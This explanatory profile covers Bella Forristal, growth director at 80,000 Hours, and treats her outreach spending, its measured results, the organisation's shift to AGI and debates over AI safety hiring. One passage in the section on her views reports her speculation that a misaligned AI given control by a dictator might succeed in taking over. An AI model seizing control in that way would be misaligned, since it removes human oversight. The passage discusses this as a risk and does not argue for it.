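# Bella Forristal on AI safety careers and effective altruism outreach

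## Who is Bella Forristal and what is her job at 80,000 Hours?

Bella Forristal is director of growth at 80,000 Hours, a London-based nonprofit that offers free career advice and now focuses on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Her job is to bring new people to that advice, most of which is written by other staff.

80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. They usually compare problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money and labour already goes to the problem) and tractability (how much difference extra work would make). They still reach different answers. Some give to health charities in poor countries or campaign for farmed animals, while others try to prevent catastrophes that could end civilisation. They argue about these priorities on the EA Forum, the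 movement's main public discussion site, where most of Forristal's writing appears.

Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, which is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. According to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, Todd ran it while it grew from a lecture to a student society and then to an organisation. Niel Bowerman is now chief executive, with a staff of about sixty. They produce a career guide, a podcast, videos, a job board, reviews of particular careers, and "problem profiles", which each explain one world problem and rate how pressing it is. Anyone can apply for a one-to-one call with an adviser. The menu in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last modified in September 2026, lists nine AI-focused paths, including technical research, policy, security, hardware, advocacy and grantmaking. People in the field use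 the term "AI safety careers" for jobs like these, which are meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

80,000 Hours has its effect through other people. Someone hears of it, perhaps from an advertisement or a friend, and signs up for the newsletter. They read articles or listen to the podcast, and some speak to an adviser. A few then change their career plans, and fewer still end up in a job the organisation thinks important. In a February 2023 post about her work there, Forristal put the average time from first hearing of 80,000 Hours to changing career plans at about two years. She expected that most people who arrive through outreach would never change their plans.

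Many of those who do change plans get involved in the EA community in the process, so 80,000 Hours also brings people into the movement it came from. In an older forum post about its place in that movement, the organisation reported that it had become the most common way people discover effective altruism, but admitted that it was not the ideal introduction for everyone. Whoever runs its outreach therefore has some influence over who joins EA as well as who applies for jobs.

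### From student organising to director of growth

Forristal studied classics and philosophy at Oxford, with a particular interest in ethics and non-human animals. She worked in movement building at Effective Altruism Oxford, a local group, and was on the co-founding team of the Global Challenges Project, which works with university students. She also mentions on her forum profile an internship at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. She gives no dates for these roles, but lists them all as coming before her job at 80,000 Hours.

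80,000 Hours had tried a dedicated outreach role once before Forristal joined, moving an existing staff member into it in 2020, but the arrangement did not work out and that person left the role. In mid-2021 the organisation decided to hire someone new to do outreach full-time. Forristal started in mid-January 2022 and was the only person on the job for most of that year. Her early pilots went well enough for the organisation to expand the budget and the team. She ran a hiring round, and two colleagues joined her, one at the end of November 2022 and the other in February 2023. By then she was acting as head of marketing. The marketing programme was part of the website team but raised its own money from funders, because its spending was so different from that of the rest of 80,000 Hours.

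In July 2024 she advertised for a marketer, a head of video and a new head of marketing. The following month 80,000 Hours held a public question session for applicants on the EA Forum, where Forristal and her colleague Huon Porteous answered as hiring managers. When one applicant asked whether job titles were negotiable, she replied that they mostly were, but that only directors and programme leads could use "director" or "head of". Her own titles therefore indicate rank.

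The marketing search seems to have gone badly. Forristal later wrote that she had failed to hire in 2024 despite hundreds of hours of effort, and gave this as one reason the organisation did not invest more in digital marketing. When 80,000 Hours advertised for an engagement specialist in April 2025, the listing described her as director of growth, on a team of two with Nik Mastroddi. The team's job was to increase reach (how many people come across the organisation) and engagement (how much they then use what it offers).

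Mastroddi is now marketing lead, and the staff list also includes an outreach specialist and a strategic growth analyst. Chana Messinger heads video, although Forristal helped start the organisation's YouTube channel, AI in Context. In 2026 Forristal promoted the American launch of the *80,000 Hours* book, which she called possibly one of the biggest opportunities in a while for EA's growth.

### What she writes and what others write

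Bella Forristal, whose name appears on 80,000 Hours' announcements and job listings, wrote in 2023 that "my responsibility is for outreach and promotion" and that others write and handle the advice, the website and the podcast. She was answering a commenter on her post about outreach, who had asked whether the organisation planned to adapt its advice for people who start with less money and fewer credentials. She passed the question to the content team and posted a colleague's reply.

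Her 80,000 Hours author archive supports this. In March 2026 it held fourteen items. Five are job listings, and one, from September 2025, announces the organisation's newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. Six more are promotional pages, including ones for an eight-week career-planning course and MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. None of these twelve is an essay about AI or AI safety careers.

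The last two are problem profiles, and only one of them, *Wild animal suffering* (2022), is hers. A seven-minute audio version from September 2022 credits Forristal as the author. Staff have since updated the text, so individual sentences may not be her own, but the sections are the same. *Wild animal suffering* starts with numbers. Almost all wild animals are juvenile invertebrates, not the healthy adult foxes and songbirds people picture, and in some species only one in millions survives to adulthood. Hunger, disease and parasites fill many of these short lives. The profile argues that this isn't good just because it is natural, since smallpox was natural too.

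Deciding what to do about it is harder, because ecosystems are so complicated that nobody can predict the results of an intervention with much confidence. The profile suggests caution, close monitoring and reversible steps. It gives the cause a middling rating of "sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities. Its one brief link to AI is that concern for wild animals might set a precedent for concern about digital minds, if they turn out to be sentient.

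Forristal did not write the other profile, which covers biological catastrophes. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, the author identifies himself as Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The same text appeared on the EA Forum under his name and the same title (Lewis, 2020), almost two years before she joined the staff. The archive dates the entry to March 2023. An edit or new upload from her account would explain that date, but this is a guess.

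### Her views on AI and on priorities

The main sources for her opinions are her forum comments, which she signs with her first name. Many of them, in the collection *All of Bella's Comments + Replies*, answer job applicants or thank people for their posts. The few that touch on AI or on the choice between causes are a sentence or a short paragraph long and usually hedged. They show which way she leans but not a worked-out position, and there is no reason to read them as her employer's policy.

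While she was head of marketing, Forristal listed her interests as animal advocacy, moral circle expansion (the effort to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings) and normative ethics. She now lists AI safety first, followed by animal advocacy and "ethics / metaethics". Over the same period, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, so the new order may reflect her job as much as a change in her views.

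Forristal has changed her mind about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. She was a committed moral realist until 2021, then tried hard to find a foundation for the view that did not feel arbitrary, but failed. In a forum poll on whether morality is objective, she marked herself at 50% disagreement. She still thinks she has specific and unchanging moral reasons to do particular things.

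Forristal has claimed that animal welfare is "100x more neglected" than global development, though she did not show how she arrived at that figure. She guessed that it is also very much larger in scale, but she was unsure how much larger because it is hard to trade off humans against animals. The comment falls between August 2024 and March 2025 in her history and was probably part of a debate the forum held in October 2024. In *Discussion thread*, Tremlett (2024) asked users whether an extra $100 million would do more good if spent on animal welfare than on global health. Forristal first wrote "global health" and then corrected it to global development, so if she was responding to that debate, her figure was for a different comparison.

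Her profile of wild animal suffering makes clear that neglectedness alone doesn't make a cause a priority, since a cause can receive almost no money and still offer little that anyone can safely do. Elsewhere on the forum, she strongly agreed with a user who thought that people who believe their project helps the world most should regularly look at the horrors of factory farming and explain why their project matters more. That test is demanding for work on speculative risks, including those from AI.

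Forristal also voted in a March 2025 debate hosted by Tremlett. *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) asked whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Users voted on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement that reducing extinction risk should come first. Forristal marked 29% agreement and explained that this was mostly because of her "unfortunately-dim view" of the tractability of improving those futures. The site soon displayed her vote as 14%. She wrote that she had not changed her mind, and a colleague of Tremlett's traced the change to a bug that had altered everyone's comments.

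Forristal's vote can't be read as a vote for AI safety, because a footnote defined "our" to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AI systems wiped out humanity and survived, that would arguably not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in the thread that preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore almost entirely a matter of improving futures in which "we" survive. Another participant, William Kiely, ignored the footnote because he found it too far from ordinary usage. The day after Forristal voted, Tremlett conceded that the definition was becoming a problem. Forristal did not say which reading she had used.

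Her reason is clearer than her vote, and others in the thread, including Tremlett, shared it. The user zdgroff disagreed because he suspected that improving the future is not much less tractable than preventing extinction. He pointed to work on democratic institutions in the age of AI and on political processes for digital minds.

Forristal's most direct remark about AI risk came on 19 May 2026, in reply to a colleague. Michelle Hutchinson, director of studio and strategy at 80,000 Hours, had asked why longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) now worry less about human extinction and more about a small group of people seizing extreme power. Hutchinson (2026) offered several explanations in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, looked more promising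 than many had expected. AI was advancing at a pace that gave ambitious people time to plan how to use it, but perhaps not enough time for governments to adapt. American government was also in worse shape than she had hoped. She remained unsure how far to shift focus, because most attempts to affect the distant future have no lasting effect, whereas extinction is permanent.

Within half an hour Forristal suggested that the two dangers might be connected. A totalitarian ruler might hand more control to an AI system in order to stay in power. If the system were misaligned, its attempt to take over would then be more likely to succeed, or would come sooner. Somebody who cared only about extinction would therefore have a reason to worry about tyranny too. She offered this as a concern that might be motivating other people. She then added, "more vaguely", her own feeling that it is bad news for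 alignment if governments or others who want power believe advanced AI will help them. Hutchinson called it a good point.

In the same discussion, MacAskill argued that humanity survives in most scenarios where AI disempowers it. He put the chance that it would then last beyond 2100 at more than half, perhaps 80% or higher. If he is right, tyranny is less likely to lead to extinction than Forristal's example implies, though his estimate doesn't affect how likely tyranny is to lead to loss of control over AI.

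## How did she expand the audience of 80,000 Hours, and what did it achieve?

Forristal has written much more about marketing than about AI. In her main piece on marketing, a February 2023 forum post, she explained why 80,000 Hours had started to spend heavily on reaching new people. She argued that its advice had already helped many people move into work on pressing problems, at what the organisation believed was a reasonable cost, so reaching more people should lead to more career changes. She also argued that a larger audience was one of the best available ways to grow EA, since so many people discover the movement through 80,000 Hours.

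Her other reasons were practical. Sign-ups are easy to count, so she could usually tell quickly if a campaign was failing and try something else. Many of the activities took little staff time and could expand with more money. There was also plenty of room to grow. According to a job advertisement from that summer, *80,000 Hours is hiring for a marketer*, about 90% of American college graduates had never heard of effective altruism. Internal calculations also suggested that outreach was a cost-effective way to get people into the careers the organisation valued most, though Forristal didn't include the calculations in her post.

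### What the money bought

Marketing spending rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. Of this, $1.04 million went on free books, $910,000 on sponsored creators and $338,000 on digital ads. Annual newsletter sign-ups rose from 30,000 to 167,000.

Sponsorships were the biggest source of growth. 80,000 Hours paid YouTubers, podcasters and newsletter writers to mention it to their audiences, and one especially large deal brought in around 18,000 subscribers. Its digital ads ran on Facebook, Instagram, Google search and YouTube, and most were aimed narrowly at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities.

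Anyone who joined the newsletter could also claim a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, *The Precipice* or the organisation's own *80,000 Hours*. More than half chose *80,000 Hours*. Forristal told one commenter that she had sent out 46,000 books, which works out at roughly $23 each. Another commenter, Madhav Malhotra, was surprised that the books cost more than the ads and asked why she didn't send ebooks. She answered that the books encouraged people to subscribe, but she thought most of their value came from people reading them, and people are more likely to read something that arrives in the post. In a survey of recipients, 89% said they had read at least some of the book and 38% said they had read it all. She warned that both numbers were probably too high, because keen readers are more likely to answer surveys and people overstate what they have read.

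Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds work on global catastrophic risks. Its *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $3 million in June 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.9 million more in two grants during 2023, and Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025) lists another $2.7 million. Open Philanthropy presumably kept renewing its support because it thought the work was worthwhile, but the short grant notices don't estimate the results.

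A rough calculation shows what the spending has to achieve. Between 2021 and 2022 the marketing budget rose by $2.53 million and the yearly number of new subscribers by 137,000. If marketing caused the whole rise, each extra subscriber cost about $18.50. The cost per career change then depends on how many subscribers eventually change career:

| Assumed share of extra subscribers who change career | Cost per career change |
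|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about $1,850 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about $18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about $185,000 |

These shares are assumptions. The most optimistic one is close to the organisation's past record if a "career change" means any significant change of plans that someone reports. According to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2021), more than 3,000 people had reported one by July 2021, when the newsletter had between 170,000 and 180,000 subscribers. That is about one for every sixty subscribers, although some of the 3,000 may never have subscribed. People who arrive through an advertisement should report changes at a lower rate, for reasons Forristal gave.

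In 2022, 167,000 people joined the subscriber list, but the total grew by only about 108,000. Unless 80,000 Hours counted the two figures differently, tens of thousands of people unsubscribed or dropped off the list that year.

### From subscribers to careers

Forristal chose newsletter sign-ups as her main target partly because subscribers spend about twice as much recorded time on the website as other visitors. Jakub Kraus objected that people might subscribe because they already like the website. She agreed that this must explain some of the difference, but still thought the newsletter had a substantial effect of its own, because traffic to a page jumps whenever the newsletter links to it. Those jumps are decent evidence that the newsletter gets people to read an article, but not that it gets them to change jobs.

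The people she reached were also less promising than earlier readers. She used the word "inclination" for how likely somebody is to eventually change career plans to work on one of the world's most pressing problems. By almost all her measures, people found through marketing had significantly less inclination, on average, than comparison groups who had found 80,000 Hours by other routes. She didn't think this ruled out marketing, since an advertisement that reaches a thousand indifferent people and ten very interested ones can still be worth buying. She said the internal calculations already allowed for the lower average.

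Her best evidence that ads can change careers was a small 2017 experiment, from before she joined. 80,000 Hours ran some social media ads and followed up eighteen months later. Seventy people who had first heard of the organisation through those ads said yes when asked whether engaging with it had changed their career plans "in any way". At least one had moved into a career the organisation was especially excited about.

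This shows that such changes happen, but it doesn't give a rate, because Forristal didn't report how much the ads cost or how many people they reached. "In any way" also includes small changes. If one new subscriber in 100 reported a change of plans, and one in 70 of those entered an especially valuable career, each such career would cost about $130,000 at 2022 prices. That could be good value for someone who then spends decades on an important problem, but the money would be wasted on someone who was going to do so anyway. The estimate is also based on a single known person, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

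Yonatan Cale questioned her about this step, which he thought was where a project like hers was most likely to fail. He asked what she was measuring and observing that made her think marketing led people to take high-impact jobs. She referred him back to the 2017 ads, the growth in audience and a few promising people she had already met, but said she didn't have permission to describe those people publicly. Given the two-year lag, she couldn't have had much more evidence after one year.

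Time alone wouldn't have settled the matter, because the organisation's measures of career change were weak for all its programmes. In a comment on *80,000 Hours two-year review* (80000_Hours, 2023), a forum post covering 2021 and 2022, Vaidehi Agarwalla quoted results from the 2022 user survey. Of 1,021 respondents who thought 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 had taken a different job or course and put the chance that they wouldn't otherwise have done so at 30% or more. Staff judged 19 of the cases most impressive. The figures cover all kinds of users, not only those who came through ads.

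Brenton Mayer, who had been responsible for impact evaluation, replied that he had never found a single measure he would rely on. The best candidate lagged by years and took hundreds of hours to compile. It also depended on judgement calls that the same person might make differently on another day. Most of the cases came from interviews, where people might tell staff what the staff wanted to hear.

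The evidence lacks a comparison between people who saw the ads and similar people who didn't. 80,000 Hours could in principle withhold ads from a random part of its target audience and count career changes in both groups several years later. But such changes are so rare that the experiment would need an enormous sample.

### Challenges from forum users

Cillian Crosson noticed in the same review that website engagement time was only about 10% higher in 2022 than in 2020, even though the marketing budget had grown roughly twentyfold, or more than tenfold excluding the free books. Engagement time had fallen by 20% in 2021 and risen by 38% in 2022.

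Forristal, replying to Crosson under the 80000_Hours post, said that most of the spending came in the second half of 2022, and that engagement rose by 50% between the second halves of the two years. She admitted that this was still far less than the rise in spending, and gave several more reasons for the gap. She had focused on finding new people rather than getting them to read more, and the people she found were less interested. Older articles lose readers as they go out of date and slip down search results. The pandemic had made 2020 an unusually good year. The website figures also left out time spent reading the free books, which she put at tens of thousands of hours and possibly more than 100,000. The website was getting about 8,000 hours a month at the time, so the higher figure would equal about a year of use of the whole site.

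Her colleague Arden, who managed the website's content, added two causes unrelated to marketing: the organisation had stopped updating its popular career guide in 2019, and it published little new writing in 2021. Together these explanations make the 10% figure a poor test of the marketing. They don't show that the marketing was good value, and one of them, the weaker interest of new readers, is evidence that it wasn't.

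Forristal had raised several possible harms before anyone else did. EA might grow too fast and lose what is distinctive about it, or attract more people than it has useful work for. Repeated ads might annoy people. A clumsy first encounter might also put someone off ideas that a better explanation would have persuaded them of later, a problem she called "idea inoculation". She guessed that without such efforts the movement would grow far more slowly than it should, but she didn't think this was obvious.

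Peter Wildeford asked whether she planned to monitor these risks. She listed user interviews, surveys, tests of different messages and discussions on social media. She said annoyance was the hardest to study because annoyed people leave and don't want to give feedback. She had run one survey about some very frequent ads but didn't trust it because the sample was small and biased.

The risk she could do most to reduce was that her marketing would make EA less diverse. Many of her most successful placements were on science and engineering channels or in productivity and entrepreneurship circles, whose audiences are heavily male. People who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours had historically been slightly more likely to be male than the movement's average, but slightly less likely to be white. She had considered diversity when choosing creators but had not prioritized it over reach, and she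 planned to look for better methods during 2023. A user called MHR worried about a vicious circle in which EA looks homogeneous, other people stay away, and marketers then buy more ads aimed at the groups that still respond.

### Paying for views

Forristal's team also paid for a video about AI risk. On 21 March 2024, Bella (2024) introduced two films of about ten minutes each in *Videos on the world's most pressing problems, by 80,000 Hours*. *Could AI wipe out humanity?* and *The next Black Death (or worse)* summarise the organisation's problem profiles on AI and catastrophic pandemics. The writer and director Phoebe Brooks was their main creator, and Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organisation's podcast, narrated them.

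Forristal didn't give the total spending, but she said an extra hour of attention cost about 100 times less to buy for the videos than for written articles. The articles already existed, while the videos had to be made. With production costs included, the videos were still about ten times cheaper per hour.

One commenter found it suspicious that the AI video had 1.1 million views at that point but only about 500 likes and 50 comments, and suggested relying on organic growth, meaning viewers who arrive without paid promotion. Forristal confirmed that her team had bought ads. She agreed that organic growth would have made the video more credible, but thought far fewer people would have seen it. YouTube's recommendations are unpredictable, and they favour exciting topics and channels that upload regularly. She also pointed out that viewers watched 58.7% of the video on average, and a quarter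 watched all of it.

The same commenter guessed that paid viewers watch far less, perhaps 5%. Forristal replied that, as far as she could tell from Google's data, the average included all the ads shown on YouTube, though the figures on other platforms were a lot worse. If the average holds for every view, people spent over 100,000 hours watching the AI video, about 70% of the total time spent on the website in 2023. But an hour of a video that someone saw as an advertisement is probably worth less than an hour of an article they chose to read, and the video may not have had their full attention.

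### What happened after 2022

In an April 2025 advertisement for an engagement specialist, 80,000 Hours reported that people were spending 6.5 times as many hours with its material as before it began investing in growth in 2022. It had over 500,000 newsletter subscribers and a marketing budget of just under $3 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2024) had given the same figures for hours and subscribers the previous July.

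A few months later, in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported a much smaller increase of 30% in total engagement hours between 2022 and 2024. The two figures can't be compared directly because the later one is measured from 2022, when marketing had already expanded, and leaves out most of the time that came from paid marketing. The gap suggests that a lot of the growth in the larger figure was time people spent with promoted material.

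The yearly figures in the review show where growth was strong and where it wasn't:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 170,725 | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 |
| Website visits | 2.8 million | 4.6 million | 6.0 million | 6.6 million |
| Hours spent on the website | 86,822 | 119,649 | 153,164 | 157,239 |
| Applications for career advice | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
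| Advising calls | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |

Subscribers more than tripled in three years. Total time spent on the website rose by about 80%, while the average visit fell from about 1.8 minutes to 1.4, as one would expect if newer visitors were less interested. Applications for advice more than quadrupled, which is the most encouraging result because applying takes effort and suggests that the applicant is thinking seriously about their career. Marketing wasn't the only cause of that increase, since staff also made the website's application prompts more effective in late 2021. The number of calls hardly changed after 2022 because 80,000 Hours had too few advisers and became more selective, so extra applicants mostly gave it more people to choose from.

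80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and the results met or exceeded expectations on average. But its own impact analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the ads weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and to put more effort into material that people find without paid promotion, starting with video. The book giveaway, which had sent out nearly 123,000 books in three years, continued. The impact analysis is the most important evidence about the programme, because staff considered who was signing up as well as how many, and they had little reason to be harsh on their own work. However, the published summary doesn't give the method or the cost per promising user.

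The cut also confirmed that the spending had been bringing in readers, though there was doubt about how many of them were the right audience. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, subscriber growth slowed and website visits fell in the second half of 2025, mainly because the team was spending less on getting people to subscribe.

80,000 Hours kept advertising. Its *Open position*, a listing for a marketer with a June 2026 deadline, put the yearly budget at around $2 million, covering digital ads, YouTube sponsorships and campaigns for the new book. The team hoped to expand quickly over the next few years.

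### Why she didn't spend more

In December 2025 Forristal explained her side of this in a debate about hiring. Anna Pitner, a digital marketer, had argued on the forum in *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth* (Pitner, 2025) that EA organisations hire too many people to write and manage their reputations and too few to bring in new participants through measurable channels. Pitner estimated that about eight in ten marketing-related jobs in the movement were in writing and reputation management, but called this a rough impression and admitted that her profession might bias her. She found the pattern strange in a movement so devoted to measurement.

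Forristal replied that 80,000 Hours had already put millions of dollars and years of staff time into digital growth. She gave three reasons for not investing more. After the failed hiring search of 2024, her team had too little capacity to plan and run campaigns. The results she cared about most came too slowly, since career changes can take years. And there was evidence that digital marketing is "perhaps less likely" than other channels to find the people who will really love the organisation's advice. She compared this to a company whose ads bring in customers who each spend less over their lifetime.

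Her 2023 argument that outreach has unusually good feedback is compatible with the point about slow results because the two claims concern different stages. She could see quickly whether an ad produced subscribers, but it took years to find out whether those subscribers changed careers. In the meantime, subscriber numbers could make a campaign look better than it was.

Other organisations had mixed results with digital marketing. A commenter who had started the communications and growth work at Giving Green, which raises money for climate causes, had seen no real return from it. The charity had too few donors to learn anything from its email tests, and small organisations couldn't keep paying for experiments in the hope of a later return. Kaya Guides, by contrast, recruited participants for its programme through ads on Meta's platforms and had cut the cost to around $1 per participant. It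 also tracked the results directly, which is much easier when the goal is to enrol people in a programme than to change their careers.

Pitner thought many EA organisations give up on digital marketing after a few failed attempts, whereas a business would keep trying until something worked. That criticism is fair for a charity that stops after one small campaign, but it fits 80,000 Hours less well, since 80,000 Hours cut back only after spending millions. Pitner thought 80,000 Hours was one of the organisations doing digital marketing relatively well, and suggested that it might have reached diminishing returns on advertising.

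Of Forristal's three reasons, hiring could directly fix only the shortage of staff. A larger team could run more campaigns, but if ads tend to reach the wrong people, those campaigns would mostly reach more of the wrong people. Better targeting might help, and the 2026 listing asked for someone who would check whether the results that advertising platforms report "hold up against actual downstream outcomes".

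## Whom does she want to recruit into AI safety careers?

To target its ads better, 80,000 Hours has to know whom it most wants to reach. Deciding this became harder in March 2025, when it decided to focus its new work on making the arrival of AGI go well.

### The turn to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept researching and writing about many others. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for narrowing its work. Staff thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people could still influence those rules. And the organisation believed it could help more people do so while it was still possible.

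80,000 Hours (2025) posted the same announcement on the EA Forum, where Bowerman later described the plans for each programme. Writers would stop producing new articles on topics unrelated to AI safety, though the old ones would stay online. The share of podcast episodes about AI would rise from about 40% to about 80%. The job board would list fewer jobs in areas such as global health and animal welfare. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so their work would change least. Staff would choose what to work on by how much it helps AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI, so work on pandemics could still qualify. 80,000 Hours also said in the announcement that it didn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

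Many forum readers were sorry to lose a trusted adviser that covered many causes. In the comment with the most votes, a user called Rockwell supported the AGI work but wanted a separate organisation to do it under another name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building its reputation, and smaller groups couldn't quickly replace it. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, replied that they had considered a second website and might still build one. But they also had to decide what to do with the existing site, which didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. Nick Laing found the announcement insensitive to people working on global health and animal welfare, and Bowerman apologised.

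The user zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, raised the problem that most people in EA don't rank existential risk first, and about 30% say they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, agreed that the audience for outreach might shrink. But Koehler hoped to attract new people, such as older readers who respond to urgency, and thought the total impact could still rise because some careers do far more good than others.

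Noah Birnbaum, who helps run the EA group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending new students to 80,000 Hours for career advice. Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement, because students would now know where the advice was likely to lead. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that an adviser can, like most therapists, hold strong views without pressing them on people. He thought 80,000 Hours was moving from making decisions with the people it advised to recruiting them for particular jobs.

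Other critics questioned the strategy itself. Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI stalled before it transformed society (it has not stalled since). Koehler accepted that the organisation's reputation might suffer, but said a slowdown would probably be better for the world. Geoffrey Miller argued that nobody has a safe way to build AGI and that 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies. He wanted it to campaign for a complete halt. Koehler was less pessimistic about AGI than Miller and thought a worldwide halt was less achievable, but said that working out how a pause could function would fit the new strategy.

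### Students, specialists or both

A month later, an anonymous reader asked Forristal whether the change meant that 80,000 Hours would keep looking for ambitious, altruistic young people in its outreach or go after people who already had relevant skills, such as machine-learning professionals and lawyers. She gave the "kind-of-annoying but true" answer "some of both!" in a reply under the engagement specialist listing that 80,000 Hours had posted three days earlier.

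She expected a fairly high proportion of new outreach to go towards people especially well suited to AGI work. But she also wanted to keep reaching the people in the old audience who were easiest to reach, and to keep many of the methods that had worked before. Her team could run those methods efficiently, and she thought 80,000 Hours should expect some regression to the mean if it made big changes to something that had worked unusually well.

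Regression to the mean is the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Suppose a hundred bands each release a song and one song becomes a worldwide hit. The band that made it is probably talented, but probably also got lucky in ways nobody can fully explain. If it then changes its style completely, its next song will probably do better than the average band's but worse than the hit. Forristal thinks 80,000 Hours has been very valuable to a certain kind of person. She and her colleagues have theories about why but can't be sure which features matter, so a big change might accidentally remove an important one.

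This is a good reason to keep the old audience while trying out a new one, but it doesn't show how much to spend on each. If experienced engineers responded half as often as students but were three times as useful to the field, they would be the better target. People also usually take about two years to change their plans after seeing an ad, so a student who saw one in 2025 might change plans in 2027 and then need several years of training. That would be too late to do much if AGI arrived by 2030.

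She said she might change course if the website changed so much that it no longer made sense to reach people without a prior interest in AI. She thought this was unlikely, at least in the near future or unless the web team changed its views. Bowerman's plans from earlier that month supported her expectation. New visitors would still start with the general career guide, and the site might add a second route for people who already wanted to help with AI.

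The listing also suggests that the old audience still mattered most, since it says 80,000 Hours wants to reach "talented, ambitious, altruistic 18–35 year olds". That range includes some specialists with ten years' experience but leaves out most senior ones. 80,000 Hours was especially keen on candidates who had written for or worked with Chinese audiences, though it didn't expect this of most applicants. The new employee would also research different groups and help decide "who we most need to reach", which suggests that the team was still working this out.

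Applicants for the job itself needed no marketing experience. They didn't have to know much about AI either, as long as they wanted to learn about its risks and were committed to reducing them. Someone with no relevant experience could expect about £60,000 a year in London.

Forristal had taken a similar approach in *AMA about roles at 80,000 Hours* (August 2024), a question session for applicants. One person worried that they had little background in EA and had worked in industries such as gambling. Forristal replied that 80,000 Hours would lose excellent staff if it only hired people with obvious EA experience or rejected anyone who had ever had a harmful career. She still thought knowledge of community building was useful, and expected the strongest candidates to be really excited about the mission. She also encouraged an applicant from banking and financial policy to consider the marketing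 job, since a generalist could learn the necessary skills.

Another reader asked why she preferred staff in London when the same salary could hire a much more experienced marketer elsewhere. She answered that people in the office absorb the team's culture and contribute to it, but she wasn't sure the policy was right. Her answers show that she cares more about general ability and commitment than about a conventional CV, but they are all about jobs on her own team, so we can't tell from them whom she would target with ads.

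### Crowded hiring rounds

Encouraging people with unusual backgrounds to apply has a drawback if hundreds of others are already competing for the same job. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) wrote that she had applied for about 25 jobs at EA-aligned organisations since January. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200. She thought employers should make more use of shared candidate lists and professional networks before running long public hiring rounds. She also questioned the usual advice to apply even if you don't meet the criteria.

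Forristal replied that many useful jobs probably get few or no applications from forum readers. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and she guessed that only 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves part of EA. She argued that even if a very high share of them were looking for work, there couldn't be hundreds of them applying for every job.

She also thought people are bad at judging whether they would suit a job. Women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personality types are more likely to rule themselves out, even when they might be excellent. Her favourite candidates often had strong transferable skills, such as organisation and good judgement, which are harder to describe in an advertisement than specific experience. Telling people to apply only if they are confident might put those people off.

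Ball answered that small and newly founded organisations had also received hundreds of applications, mostly 300 to 400. She was counting all applicants, not only those from EA, and suspected that many had applied because of EA's marketing about high-impact careers. She added that people who doubt their fit may be the best judges of it. As a woman from an ethnic minority, she also didn't want employers to consider those traits.

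Forristal's arithmetic works for applicants from EA. If a tenth of them were looking for work and each applied for 25 jobs, as Ball had, the 715 jobs would get about 17 to 35 applications each. But this doesn't answer Ball's point about the total, since anyone can use the job board. Ball asked whether any of the paid jobs on it received very few applications. Forristal didn't know, because the employers have those figures. Her own five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours each drew between 91 and 137 applicants.

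The number of applicants doesn't show how many of them could do the job. Forristal's 2024 search failed even though her hiring rounds usually drew around a hundred people. To settle the dispute, employers would need to publish how many applicants met their standard, how long each job stayed open and how often they readvertised it. To test her point about confidence, they would also need to compare applicants' confidence with their work test results.

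A commenter called Lauren, who works for a careers organisation in animal advocacy, offered some data of this kind. Her organisation published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers reposted 18% of those, compared with 2.5% of the rest. This suggests that some jobs are hard to fill, but her definition of "high-impact" was partly based on skill shortages, which may explain some of the gap. The figures are also weak evidence about AI safety.

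### What AI safety organisations lack

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents, reports that many research fellowships that train people to enter the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, the author expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. Many of them are junior and need supervision from senior researchers, who are hard to find.

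Employers also struggle to hire for operations (the work that keeps an organisation running) and for building the field. Their job advertisements seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet their expectations. For senior operations jobs, they mostly find junior people who are committed to the mission or experienced people who aren't. Much of this evidence is anecdotal or comes from a few organisations, and there is very little public data on policy jobs.

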